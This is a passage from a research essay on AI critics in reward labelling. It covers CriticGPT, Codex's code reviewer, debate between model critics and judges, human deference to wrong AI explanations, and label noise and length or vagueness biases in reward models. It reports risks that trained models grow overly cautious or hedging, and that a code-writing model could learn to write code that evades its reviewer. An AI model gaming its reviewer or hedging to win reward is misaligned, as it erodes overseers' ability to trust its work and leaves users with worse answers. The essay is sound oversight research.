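The samples that McAleese and colleagues published show what contractors had to sort through. One task asked for two functions, to encrypt and decrypt a given string. CriticGPT objected that a solution had no error handling in case the message wasn't a string, although the task specified a string. In the same critique, it correctly pointed out that the decryption function returned bytes instead of the original text. In another sample, it faulted a program for catching errors too broadly. So the critic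 sometimes asked for more defensive code and sometimes objected to existing defensive code. A handful of samples can't show which was more common, so they can't establish the direction of any bias.

In one experiment, McAleese and colleagues did have contractors choose between two solutions to a hard competition problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed. Contractors saw a critique of each solution and had twenty minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. The critiques did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers attributed this to the critic's failure to spot bugs that had survived heavy sampling. They used an early critic without the search.

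A null result on average accuracy could also come from gains on some pairs offsetting losses on others. To detect this, the researchers would have had to report accuracy separately for pairs in which the critic faulted the correct solution and pairs in which it faulted the wrong one. That breakdown would also have given a rough deference rate.

### Twenty-four per cent against six

Another result in the 2024 paper comes closer to showing wrongful rejection, because it starts from answers a rater had already approved. McAleese and colleagues took answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of them not about code, and had CriticGPT criticise them without the search procedure. Where the critique named a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of cases the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially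 lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the answers the first had called flawless.

The 18-point gap may overstate how many flaws people had missed, because the two percentages appear to have different denominators. The 24% seems to cover only the answers that the critic had flagged, whereas the 6% covers flawless-rated answers in general. If the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, 24% of that quarter is 6% of the whole, and reviewing the flagged answers with a critique would have found no more problems than a plain second reading. If it flagged nearly all of them, most of the gap remains. The paper does not give the share of answers flagged.

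Even among the flagged answers, the 24% could be any mixture of real flaws found and contractors persuaded by false critiques. If 24% of those answers had a serious flaw, contractors could have reached that figure by accepting every true critique and no false one. If only 6% did, the rate that second readers reported unaided, contractors could have reached it by accepting every true critique and also marking down about 19% of the sound answers. The 6% is itself unreliable, since an unaided reader misses flaws and sometimes objects to things that are fine.

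Some evidence suggests that many of the flaws were real. In about three-quarters of cases the contractors did not report a serious problem, so they were not just agreeing with the critic. When the researchers prioritized answers whose critiques the reward model scored highly, contractors found problems more often and the rate of invented problems fell, as one would expect if the contractors could tell good critiques from bad ones.

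Persuasion may also have played a part. The critic had trained on code, but most of these answers were on other subjects, where a contractor often can't check a critique by running a program. In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing invented problems, but it gives no rate. The contractors with critiques also seem to have answered a more leading question, about whether the critique had found a problem, while the second readers rated the answer.

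The form of the help may also matter. In the fact-checking study *Human-AI Complementarity*, an assistant's verdict and reasoning misled raters when the assistant was wrong, but search results alone did not. Raters who saw only search results also gained nothing when the assistant was right, and the researchers suspect that they ignored the results. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) cites other work in which raters who saw a model's evidence without its verdict avoided over-reliance. A critique usually states a conclusion and argues for it, so it is closer to a verdict with reasoning than to evidence alone.

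The paper's design cannot show whether critiques helped reviewers find real bugs or persuaded them of invented ones. A better design would show reviewers the critique for a random half of the answers the critic flagged, then use specialists or hidden tests to determine which answers were sound. The researchers could also measure persuasion directly by slipping in critiques they knew to be false and recording how often these led reviewers to mark down sound answers.

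### From critic to code reviewer

OpenAI announced in 2024 that it was beginning to integrate models like CriticGPT into its labelling pipeline, but it does not appear to have published how this affected the labels. It later described a related product, a reviewer in its coding agent Codex that comments on proposed code changes before engineers merge them. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was not suitable for practical deployment. The new reviewer can read the whole repository and run code. They found that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when given those abilities.

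For the deployed reviewer, they chose precision over recall, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. A comment should maximise

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

where C_saved is the cost that a correct comment prevents, C_verification is the cost of checking the comment, and C_false alarm is the damage done by a wrong one. Writing S, V and F for these costs, a comment is worth making when the probability that it is correct exceeds (V + F) / (S + F). If a real bug costs 10 units, checking costs 1 and a false alarm costs 4, the reviewer should speak up when it is at least 36% sure. If false alarms cost nothing, the threshold drops to 10%. If nobody has to check the comment either, the threshold is zero, and any complaint with some chance of being right is worth making.

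This helps explain why Trębacz and colleagues treat training differently from deployment. When training a model to write code, they use automated checks designed to catch as many mistakes as possible, and they accept that these may be over-sensitive. No engineer is there to be annoyed by false alarms. But if the false alarms are systematic, the policy can learn to avoid whatever triggers them, and that harm raises F and therefore the threshold.

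They warn that a model that over-optimises for the training signal may learn "overly cautious or stylised outputs that frustrate users". This is close to the hypothesis that false alarms teach hedging and defensive verbosity, and it comes from people who train such systems. They present the effect as a risk and report no measurement of it. They responded by training the deployed reviewer as a separate task.

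In deployment, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and after 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex. Trębacz and colleagues took this as a sign that the reviewer finds real issues, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. These figures don't measure precision, because an author may add an unnecessary check when that is quicker than arguing with the reviewer, or ignore a comment that is true but unimportant.

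Judging a comment can take a long time. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that even experienced engineers found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct when the code wasn't theirs. Several times she had thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and discovered only after an hour's work that it was right. A false comment could take just as long to rule out, and a rater is unlikely to spend an hour on a single comparison. She also raised the risk that models will learn to write code that evades the reviewer, which is part of the same Codex model as the code writer.

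In July 2026 OpenAI described how teams can use AGENTS.md, a file of instructions kept in the repository, to influence what its deployed reviewer comments on. OpenAI still chooses the precision and recall of the checks it uses in training.

### The experiment still missing

The full comparison that McAleese and colleagues judged too expensive would need a separate loop of critic-assisted data collection and RLHF for each setting of precision and recall. As a rough estimate, if labelling one example took as long as writing a critique did, labelling 10,000 examples for one setting would take more than 8,000 hours. Four settings of the length modifier and a control group without a critic would take more than 40,000 hours, not counting policy training.

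Counting caught bugs is a poor substitute for that experiment, because two settings could catch the same number of bugs but fault different correct programs. Someone who only counted caught bugs could therefore miss the new biases that McAleese and colleagues warned about.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a policy on labels that people made with a critic's help, though several recent studies come close. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains a policy alongside a critic, but its judge is a model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether critics improve reward labels, also with model judges. *EnGRICH* (2026) collects human critiques for up to 12,000 of 60,000 preference pairs and uses them to train a reward model, which then trains a policy, but the preference labels stay fixed, so the critiques cannot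 change them.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) filters out misleading critiques before training. A weaker model criticises a stronger model's answer, and the stronger model revises its answer after seeing the critique. The researchers keep the critique only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful. The first condition does little to catch false positives, because if the original answer was correct and the stronger model ignores a false complaint, the revision is still correct. Only the second check can then remove the critique. The filter also requires a way to tell whether an answer is correct, which is often missing in tasks where raters most need a critic.

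A smaller version of the missing experiment might be affordable. It would use programming tasks with tests hidden from the raters, so the researchers would know which programs are correct. Three groups of raters would label the same pairs of programs, one without a critic, one with a high-precision critic and one with a high-recall critic. The researchers would then train a policy on each set of labels from the same starting model. They would need to record each policy's pass rate on the hidden tests, how much unneeded checking code it writes and how often it qualifies true claims, as well as which correct programs the critic faulted.

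## When a judge believes a wrong critique and when it checks it

The worked example depended on how often a critic faults a correct answer and how often the judge then follows the critic. The OpenAI studies measured neither rate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports the first rate, and some evidence on the second, for language-model critics and judges. For human judges, the nearest evidence comes from experiments in which people checked claims with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong.

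### Five pairs of models

In each trial, a model called the proposer answers a problem. A second instance of the same model, the critic, reads the answer and says whether it agrees and why. Both then write two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model from the same developer reads the exchange and judges whether the answer is correct, without running any code. The critic can agree with the answer, whereas CriticGPT's search procedure forced it to comment on every answer.

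The main baseline is consultancy, in which the proposer writes an answer and then defends it to the judge with no critic present. Two shorter versions leave out the speeches, and the judge sees either the answer alone or the answer with the critic's first statement. The answer-only version is closest to an ordinary AI judge.

The researchers used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where hidden tests settle whether a program is correct, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a solver infers a rule from example grids and must produce the exact output grid. They scored the judges by macro-F1, because some judges approve almost everything and plain accuracy can reward that. Each of the two classes, correct answers and wrong answers, gets its own score:

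F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

For each class, TP is the number of answers the judge correctly put in it, FP is the number it wrongly put in it, and FN is the number it wrongly put in the other class. Macro-F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores. If 74 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that approves all 100 has an accuracy of 74%, but its F1 is 0.85 for correct answers and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is about 0.43.

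The table compares consultancy with the full exchange. The middle columns give percentages of all answers, and the last column gives the share of correct answers that the critic faulted, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Wrongful acceptances | Wrongful rejections | Correct answers faulted by the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
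| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0 → 8.7 | 3.5 → 3.4 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3 → 8.3 | 0.8 → 0.0 | 1% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7 → 18.5 | 2.5 → 0.8 | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5 → 13.5 | 4.6 → 3.4 | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3 → 14.9 | 10.3 → 7.5 | 16% |

The critic helped on the first three pairings, and the changes on the other two were too small to distinguish from zero. One reader objected that macro-F1 favours judges that split their verdicts evenly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) replied in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same experiments, by recalculating the gains with balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct answers and on wrong ones. The three gains stayed between 13 and 14.3 points.

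### What happened to the correct answers

In the three pairings that improved, wrongful acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points and wrongful rejections did not rise. This suggests that critics do not always raise so many false objections that judges reject more correct work. The four stronger critics faulted between 1% and 5% of correct answers, far below the 30% assumed for plain programs in the worked example. However, these critics were not trained to win arguments, and a critic rewarded in training for persuading its judge might behave worse.

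A critic can even keep a judge from rejecting correct answers. When Opus 4.5 judged bare answers to the puzzles, it wrongly rejected 21.0% of all answers, but 0.8% when it also saw the critic's first statement. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figure fell from 10.8% to zero. Neither judge could solve many of the puzzles alone, and the researchers found that such judges sometimes worked out a wrong rule and rejected the right answer for breaking it. A critic that agreed with the proposer gave them a reason to approve. However, Opus 4.5's wrongful acceptances rose from 16.0% to 19.2%.

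The researchers regard wrongful rejections as less harmful than wrongful acceptances because a rejection only withholds reward from a good answer, while an acceptance trains the policy to treat flawed reasoning as acceptable. This is a fair description of random errors, but not of false objections that cluster on some feature of correct answers. The percentages in the table can't be used to tell whether the objections cluster.

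In 65–85% of the false objections on code that the researchers reviewed, the critic traced the program by hand and made a mistake. One critic simulated a correct program for a tournament problem but skipped the line that reduced a running count at the end of each loop, and concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed to the skipped line, the critic repeated the same trace. If critics often lose track of variables that change at the end of a loop, then programs written that way would attract more false objections than equally correct programs written differently. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't sort the errors by coding style.

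False objections were rarer on the puzzles. The researchers think this is because a made-up rule has to fit several worked examples, while a made-up code trace looks plausible to anyone who isn't running the code. Most human raters comparing long programs under time pressure don't run the code.

### Testimony or a claim to check

The researchers attribute the difference between the pairings partly to whether the judge tried to verify the critic's objection or summarised it as testimony.

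One problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted some totals that no tree can reach. The Qwen3.5-35B judge, given only the program, reran the sample inputs from the problem statement and approved it. When the same judge also saw the critic's argument that the total is always at least 2n − 1, it worked out the bound itself, made up a small input that neither of the other models had tried, and correctly rejected the program.

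The gpt-oss-20B judge erred on an easier case, in which the proposer's program printed 4 for an input of zero instead of 1. The critic raised the zero case, but the judge wrongly wrote in a table that the program had a special branch for zero, and approved the program with a stated confidence of 0.99. A judge that doesn't check critiques can therefore dismiss true ones as well as accept false ones.

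To measure this, the researchers had Claude Opus read judges' rulings and mark whether each one contained real checking, such as tracing the program or building a counterexample. On the three pairings that gained, judges checked in 91% to 100% of their correct rulings when a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% under consultancy, 31% with the full exchange, and 16% when it saw just the answer and the critic's first statement. The smallest Qwen judge's rates under the same three conditions were 67%, 53% and 25%. These two judges seem to have relied on the critic instead of checking for themselves.

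Those figures cover correct rulings only, and no person checked the ratings. A judge can also check an objection and still reach the critic's conclusion. Elasky and colleagues later reported that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, the share of answers it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The gpt-oss judge's recall was 0.903 and 0.564, respectively. They concluded that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic, despite instructions to verify the answer themselves. This fits poorly with the May paper's description of the same Qwen judge as a careful verifier.

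The drop in recall overstates how much judges defer to critics, because critics tend to be wrong on hard problems, where judges would do badly anyway. It also combines two kinds of critic mistake, endorsing wrong answers and faulting correct ones. The critics endorsed wrong answers more often, so most of the harm from following a mistaken critic would come from accepting wrong answers.

The paper's counts set some limits on how often a false objection led to a wrongful rejection. Gemini's critic faulted one correct answer, and the judge approved it anyway. The weakest critic faulted correct answers in 10.7% of trials, but its judge wrongly rejected correct answers in only 7.5%, so at least about three in ten false objections didn't change the label. On the other two code pairings, false objections and wrongful rejections were about equally common, but they may have fallen on different answers,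 so these counts don't show how often the judge deferred to the critic.

A judge's own checking can also lead it to reject correct answers. In one trial the proposer and the critic correctly agreed that a program worked. The judge overruled them, claiming that the program would write to position −1 of a list and so corrupt its last element, though the line just above made that impossible. When judges rejected correct answers, the reviews usually found a detailed but mistaken derivation in the ruling.

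### Two conditions and a small sample

From these results, the researchers propose that for a critic to help, it must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check its claims. The first three pairings met both conditions. In the other two, the critic had almost no advantage over a judge reading the bare answer (slightly negative for gpt-oss, 0.7 points for the smaller Qwen models), and the judge checked less. Since both conditions failed together each time, the data can't show whether meeting only one would be enough. The researchers call their account a hypothesis that fits five pairings, and they had not tested a critic and a judge from different model families.

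An experiment on the first Qwen pairing supports the condition about the critic's advantage. When the researchers replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic, the gain from the critic shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge did much better than the weaker one without the critic, but no better with it.

The gain also depended on the prompt. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through its own example. A simpler prompt improved the weaker Qwen judge's consultancy score and cut the gain to 7.3 points, which the researchers treat as the safer estimate. With both the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, the gain was 1.9 points and no longer significant. The weaker judge had handled the original instructions poorly, which made the critic look more useful than it was.

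In June 2026 Elasky and colleagues added a mathematics setting with three of the pairings. Compared with consultancy, the critic raised macro-F1 by 15.5 points for the larger Qwen models and by 6.4 points for gpt-oss, which had gained nothing on code. The researchers count both results as successes and the smaller Qwen pairing as a failure again.

This result depends a good deal on the baseline. Judges of mathematics did worse after reading the proposer's defence than after reading the bare answer, because the defence made them too willing to agree. Compared with the bare answer, the full exchange gained 4.9 points for the larger Qwen models, but lost 0.4 for gpt-oss and 5.0 for the smaller Qwen models. Comparing with consultancy, where the judge hears only from the proposer, isolates the effect of adding an opponent. The bare-answer comparison is the relevant one for a developer who already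 uses a plain AI judge and is deciding whether to add a critic.

Mathematics also makes it harder to define a false objection. The May paper had left the subject out of its main experiments because a correct final number can rest on a faulty argument. In one trial, the critic approved a solution that reached the right answer without proving its central step. An objection to that step would have been valid, but grading by the answer key would have counted it as false.

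### People who read a wrong explanation

People also have to choose whether to check an AI system's claim or trust it. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, recruited 80 crowdworkers, 16 for each of five conditions, and asked each to judge as true or false 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check. One group had no help. Another read a short explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) that ended in a verdict, and the verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

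When the explanation was correct, readers were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for the group without help. When it was wrong, they were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% for the group without help. In the worked example, a wrong explanation lowers a reader's accuracy from p to p(1 − d), so a fall from 0.49 to 0.35 gives a deference rate d of about 0.29. The matching rate for correct explanations is about 0.67, so people deferred more to correct explanations than to wrong ones. Both estimates are rough, because each group had only 16 people, with wide differences between them.

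Many participants wrote that they trusted a wrong explanation because it was convincing, especially when it quoted a source, or because they knew nothing about the topic. Those who rejected a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. An internally consistent false critique would not give them that clue. Participants also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so any suspicion they had did not slow them down.

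Si and colleagues also tried giving people two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on the claims where the single explanation had been wrong. It fell from 87% to 73% on the others, because people now had to choose between two plausible arguments. Similarly, a rater with a critic could read a defence of the answer next to the critique. This would probably lead raters to reject fewer correct answers, but also to dismiss some true critiques.

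More recent experiments with more capable assistants found similar effects. In the fact-checking study *Human-AI Complementarity*, some raters saw quotations that the assistant had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. When the hidden verdict was correct, these raters were right 79.3% of the time, against 71.3% without help. When it was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, against 61.5% without help. The quotations therefore gave much of the benefit and did no measurable harm. A critic could similarly point to a line of code, or supply an input to try, without saying that the program is broken.

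Assistance could still mislead raters after they had practiced. In a later round with the same pool of raters, accuracy without help over the whole set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the sentences where the assistant was unsure, and showing them the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence together made them significantly less accurate than working alone.

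*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, from October 2026, covers tasks closer to supervising AI models, such as deciding whether a model is lying or whether an agent's plan is unsafe. The researchers recruited 416 raters from a pool that the recruitment site Prolific keeps for AI work, and took the majority answer from committees of three. Some raters saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Others worked through the task in parts with Google's Gemini, which had usually filled in the parts already.

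On questions that Sonnet got wrong, committees were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time with the candidate answers. On questions that Gemini got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% and 64.5% with it, because help also raised accuracy on the questions the models got right. The same calculation as before gives deference rates of about 0.44 for Sonnet and 0.40 for Gemini.

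Those two numbers are less reliable than they look. The researchers did not design the comparison to identify cause and effect. "Wrong" refers to the answer the model gave alone, which may differ from the advice on the rater's screen, and a committee's accuracy doesn't directly show how often one person defers. But when Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% and 16% of the time on two of the datasets. They could not see which candidate was the favourite, so the wrong answer presumably looked more convincing to them as well as to the model.

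### From crowdworkers to paid raters

A deference rate of roughly 0.3 to 0.45 is therefore a reasonable starting guess for people who receive a wrong conclusion with a fluent argument. This loosely agrees with the earlier finding that people adopted 61% of an AI model's wrong suggestions, since some people would have made the same mistake without the suggestion. None of these experiments showed people critiques, so it is uncertain whether paid raters would defer as much to a false one.

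Contractors like those who used CriticGPT are better placed than crowdworkers to catch a false claim, but the CriticGPT contractors spent nearly an hour on each critique, while readers in the 2023 study took about a minute per claim. Someone who labels hundreds of comparisons may work at a pace between the two, on answers that are much harder to check than a sentence about Neptune's moons. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the possibility that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer.

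The direction of the error may also matter. A false-positive critique always argues against the answer, whereas the wrong explanations in these studies argued both for and against. On detailed but unsafe plans in the October 2026 study, accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% and 84.9% with it, while accuracy on safe plans rose. Help made those raters more lenient, but a false critique would push them to be stricter. These figures don't show whether people need more or less persuading to reject something than to accept it.

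Putting the estimates into the worked example gives a rough idea of the danger. The rater in that example preferred the plain program 60% of the time. If plain and padded programs are equally common and, as the worst case, all of the critic's false objections fall on plain ones, the stronger Qwen critic, which faulted about 5% of correct programs, would fault nearly 10% of the plain ones. At a deference rate of 0.4, the preference for the plain program would fall to 58%, and a rater who always deferred would still favour it.

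The weaker Qwen critic, which faulted 16% of correct programs, would fault about a third of the plain ones. At the same deference rate, the preference would be 0.52, and it would reverse at a deference rate just above one half. With the penalty weight β at 0.1, the trained policy would write the plain program 98% of the time with no critic, 96% after training with the stronger critic, and 70% after training with the weaker one.

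## What reward models learn from wrong labels: length and vagueness

Those estimates assumed that the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences exactly. Real reward models learn from a limited number of labels, some of them wrong, and can pick up preferences that no rater meant to teach. In the relevant experiments, researchers deliberately swapped labels or tested trained reward models for preferences that people do not share. None of these experiments involved critics.

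### People who defended an answer they had rejected

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to each pick the better answer in 20 pairs of short answers from the HH-RLHF dataset. On half of the trials, a second page then showed the chosen answer by itself and asked for a written reason. On four of those trials per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer, under a heading that called it their choice.

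People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. Psychologists call this choice blindness, after experiments in which people failed to notice that the experimenter had swapped the photograph they picked for another. In 42 cases the written reason praised something found only in the rejected answer. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then defended as "specific and accurate" the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet. In 69 cases the reason fitted the original choice, so the person remembered something about it without noticing the swap.

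The swaps did not create wrong labels, because each person had already chosen, and no real labelling platform is known to swap choices in this way. The study also made swaps hard to notice by showing only one answer, whereas many platforms show both. The result matters for critics because many participants' preferences were too weak for them to recognise a minute later. Someone who will defend an answer they have just rejected probably has few reasons to offer against a critic's false objection. The same participants agreed with the dataset's own labels only 56.1% of the time, slightly better than chance.

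Model judges were vulnerable to pressure instead. When the experimenter calmly and falsely told a judge that it had picked the other answer, nine of fifteen models accepted the claim at most 1.5% of the time. But when the experimenter said that the other answer was much better and that the judge should reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. A critique also argues against a judge's preference, although it gives reasons and comes from another model instead of the user.

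### Swapping up to half of the labels

In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs after swapping the winner and loser in a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. The reward models started from either DeBERTa-v3-base, a text-reading model with 86 million parameters, or Gemma-2-2B, a text-generating model with 2 billion. Wu then tested them all on 8,552 pairs that kept their original labels.

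The experiment measured pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the labelled winner the higher score. It also measured the reward margin, which is the winner's score minus the loser's, averaged over the pairs. According to a fitted curve, swapping 16.3% of the labels halved DeBERTa's margin, and swapping 32.6% halved Gemma's. DeBERTa's accuracy had barely changed at 16.3%.

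| Labels swapped | Accuracy lost by DeBERTa (points) | Correlation between length and score (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0.15 |

The Bradley–Terry formula explains why wrong labels can shrink the reward gap without changing accuracy. If raters prefer an answer with probability p and someone swaps a random share s of the labels, the preference becomes ½ + (1 − 2s)(p − ½). With p = 0.90 and s = 0.20, this is 0.74. The same answer still wins, so accuracy doesn't change, but the reward gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. A reward model that fitted the corrupted labels perfectly would lose half its reward gap by the time a quarter of the labels were wrong, and sooner if most preferences were strong. Gemma's halving point is higher than that, so either the larger model was more robust to the noise than the formula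 predicts or the fitted curve overstates its robustness.

Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the reward model's accuracy by less than one point, but the model ordered about 11% of the test pairs differently from the one trained on clean labels. Accuracy changed little because most of the new mistakes and new successes cancelled out. A developer who checked only accuracy would miss these changes, though some of them would occur between any two training runs.

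A smaller margin weakens training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that halving every reward has the same effect on the policy as doubling the penalty weight β. A developer could compensate by lowering β, but this would strengthen the effect of every preference in the reward model, including any preference for length.

Wu also tested which answers the corrupted reward models would select. Another model generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and the reward model trained on clean labels scored the selections. Selecting with the clean model raised that score by 0.335, while selecting with the model trained on half-swapped labels didn't raise it at all. Yet every corrupted model gave its own selections higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who looked only at those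 scores would believe the answers were improving. The clean model's scores are an imperfect measure of quality, since they match only about two-thirds of the test labels and somewhat favour longer answers.

A critic would probably cause fewer wrong labels than this. The two Qwen critics described earlier faulted about 5% and 16% of correct programs. A rater who followed two-fifths of those false flags would reverse at most about 2% and 6% of the comparisons between a correct program and a wrong one. But these errors would add to those already in the data, which Wu puts at 10–15% of the labels in HH-RLHF.

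It also matters which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the widest margins, most of the signal survived, but reversing the 30% with the narrowest margins almost destroyed it in both reward models. A critic's false objections are most likely to sway a rater who has no strong preference, so its errors would tend to fall on close pairs. However, the experiment reversed every label in the chosen group, and a fallible critic would reverse far fewer.

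### How random errors could make answers longer

Wu describes the correlation between length and reward as rising from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half are swapped, and concludes that a reward model trained on pure noise orders answers by length. But 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line as length increases, while 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which compares only rank order. The Pearson correlation rose to 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped and fell back to 0.15 at 50%, where the scores had bunched around zero. The Spearman correlation of 0.39 is also moderate, with length accounting for about 15% of the variation in rank.

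Another problem is that these correlations pool the answers to all prompts, while a policy only chooses between answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published correction for length bias on five reward models, and it cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Within single prompts on the same benchmark, however, four of the corrected models favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original length preference had been in either direction. Some of the increase that Wu found may therefore come from differences between prompts, which would not affect a policy.

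Random swaps do not favour long answers. On average, they weaken the link between length and winning by the same factor as the link between correctness and winning. If the increased reliance on length is real, it must therefore come from how a model learns from a limited number of examples.

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, analyse how wrong labels affect which features are learned by simple linear classifiers with enough capacity to memorise their training data. Their classifier can rely on a feature that is always right but harder to learn, or on an easier one that is usually right, and it must memorise every example that its chosen feature gets wrong. Suppose that correctness explains all of 10,000 clean labels and length explains 80% of them. A classifier that uses length has 2,000 exceptions to memorise, and one that uses correctness has none. Randomly swapping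 30% of the labels leaves correctness with 3,000 exceptions and length with 3,800, so the advantage of learning correctness shrinks from 2,000 examples to 800.

Training tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, so a reward model can come to rely on an easier feature, such as length, once correctness predicts the labels only slightly better. In this theory, a critic that raised false objections at random could still make answers longer. Each wrong label would be another exception that correctness can't explain, which would reduce its advantage over length. So even errors that affect every style equally in the labels may favor some styles in a reward model fitted to those labels.

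How much this happens in practice is uncertain. Qiao and Low saw the effect clearly in synthetic data. On real datasets, however, they found no clear evidence that methods built to resist it performed better, and they suspect the problem is milder there. Their real-data tests included pretrained models, which reward models also start from. The mechanism also requires longer answers to win more often in the clean labels.

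Newer reward models may not favor longer answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five public reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they prepared a wrong solution, a correct one of about the same length, and a correct one that a model had padded to almost three times that length. An older DeBERTa reward model did no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths, but preferred the correct solution much more often when it was padded. Several newer models were more likely to prefer the wrong solution when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

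If a reward model favors short answers, noise that strengthens this shortcut might make the policy terser. Wu's results also may not apply to production reward models, which typically have 7 to 70 billion parameters or more, because the largest model Wu trained had 2 billion. Gemma withstood more corruption than DeBERTa, so larger models may withstand more still. Wu adds that they may also learn subtler shortcuts that hide the damage.

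### Five features that reward models overrate

Testing finished reward models on one feature at a time avoids some of these problems. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and three commercial models acting as judges, on length, list-style structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, for example by making it longer, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The two rewrites formed the test pair. The original answer was left out because rewriting leaves its own traces, such as smoother grammar, that a reward model might respond to. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided.

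On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. They preferred the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and preferred jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. Some of the conflict arises because people disagreed with each other. Individual judgments matched the majority in only 72% to 86% of cases, depending on the feature.

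The researchers looked for the source in 2,500 pairs from the dataset used to train all four reward models. When only one answer was formatted as a list, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they favoured it 54.4% of the time. Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people on the test pairs and +0.36 for the reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models turn slight patterns in the labels into strong preferences, much as a policy exaggerates a small reward gap.

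Jargon fits that conclusion less well. The reward models chose the jargon-heavy answer 47.5% of the time, no more often than such answers won in the training labels. The test differed from the training data because its jargon-heavy answers had nothing else to recommend them, and people mostly rejected them. In the training data, answers with jargon may have won because experts wrote them or because they were more detailed. A false critique could create the same confusion, because the labels don't record why an answer won.

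### Vagueness and hedging

The vagueness result is the closest available measurement of how much reward models favor hedging. For questions about research on language processing, GPT-4o rewrote each answer as a broad overview that mentioned many aspects without explaining any. The other version explained the most relevant aspect in depth, at about the same length. Reward models scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

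Three of the paper's authors served as the human judges for this feature because the questions required expertise. They agreed with one another more than the judges of any other feature did, but they knew what the study was about, so independent experts might have judged the overviews less harshly.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements do well because they are "less falsifiable", so raters penalise them less often. They didn't test this, and their label analysis identifies structure and jargon, not vagueness, as the features raters favoured. If they are right, critics that flag claims would probably strengthen the effect, which fits the worked example's prediction that such critics encourage hedging. The overviews in this experiment would also give a critic that flags omissions little to flag, because they mention almost everything.

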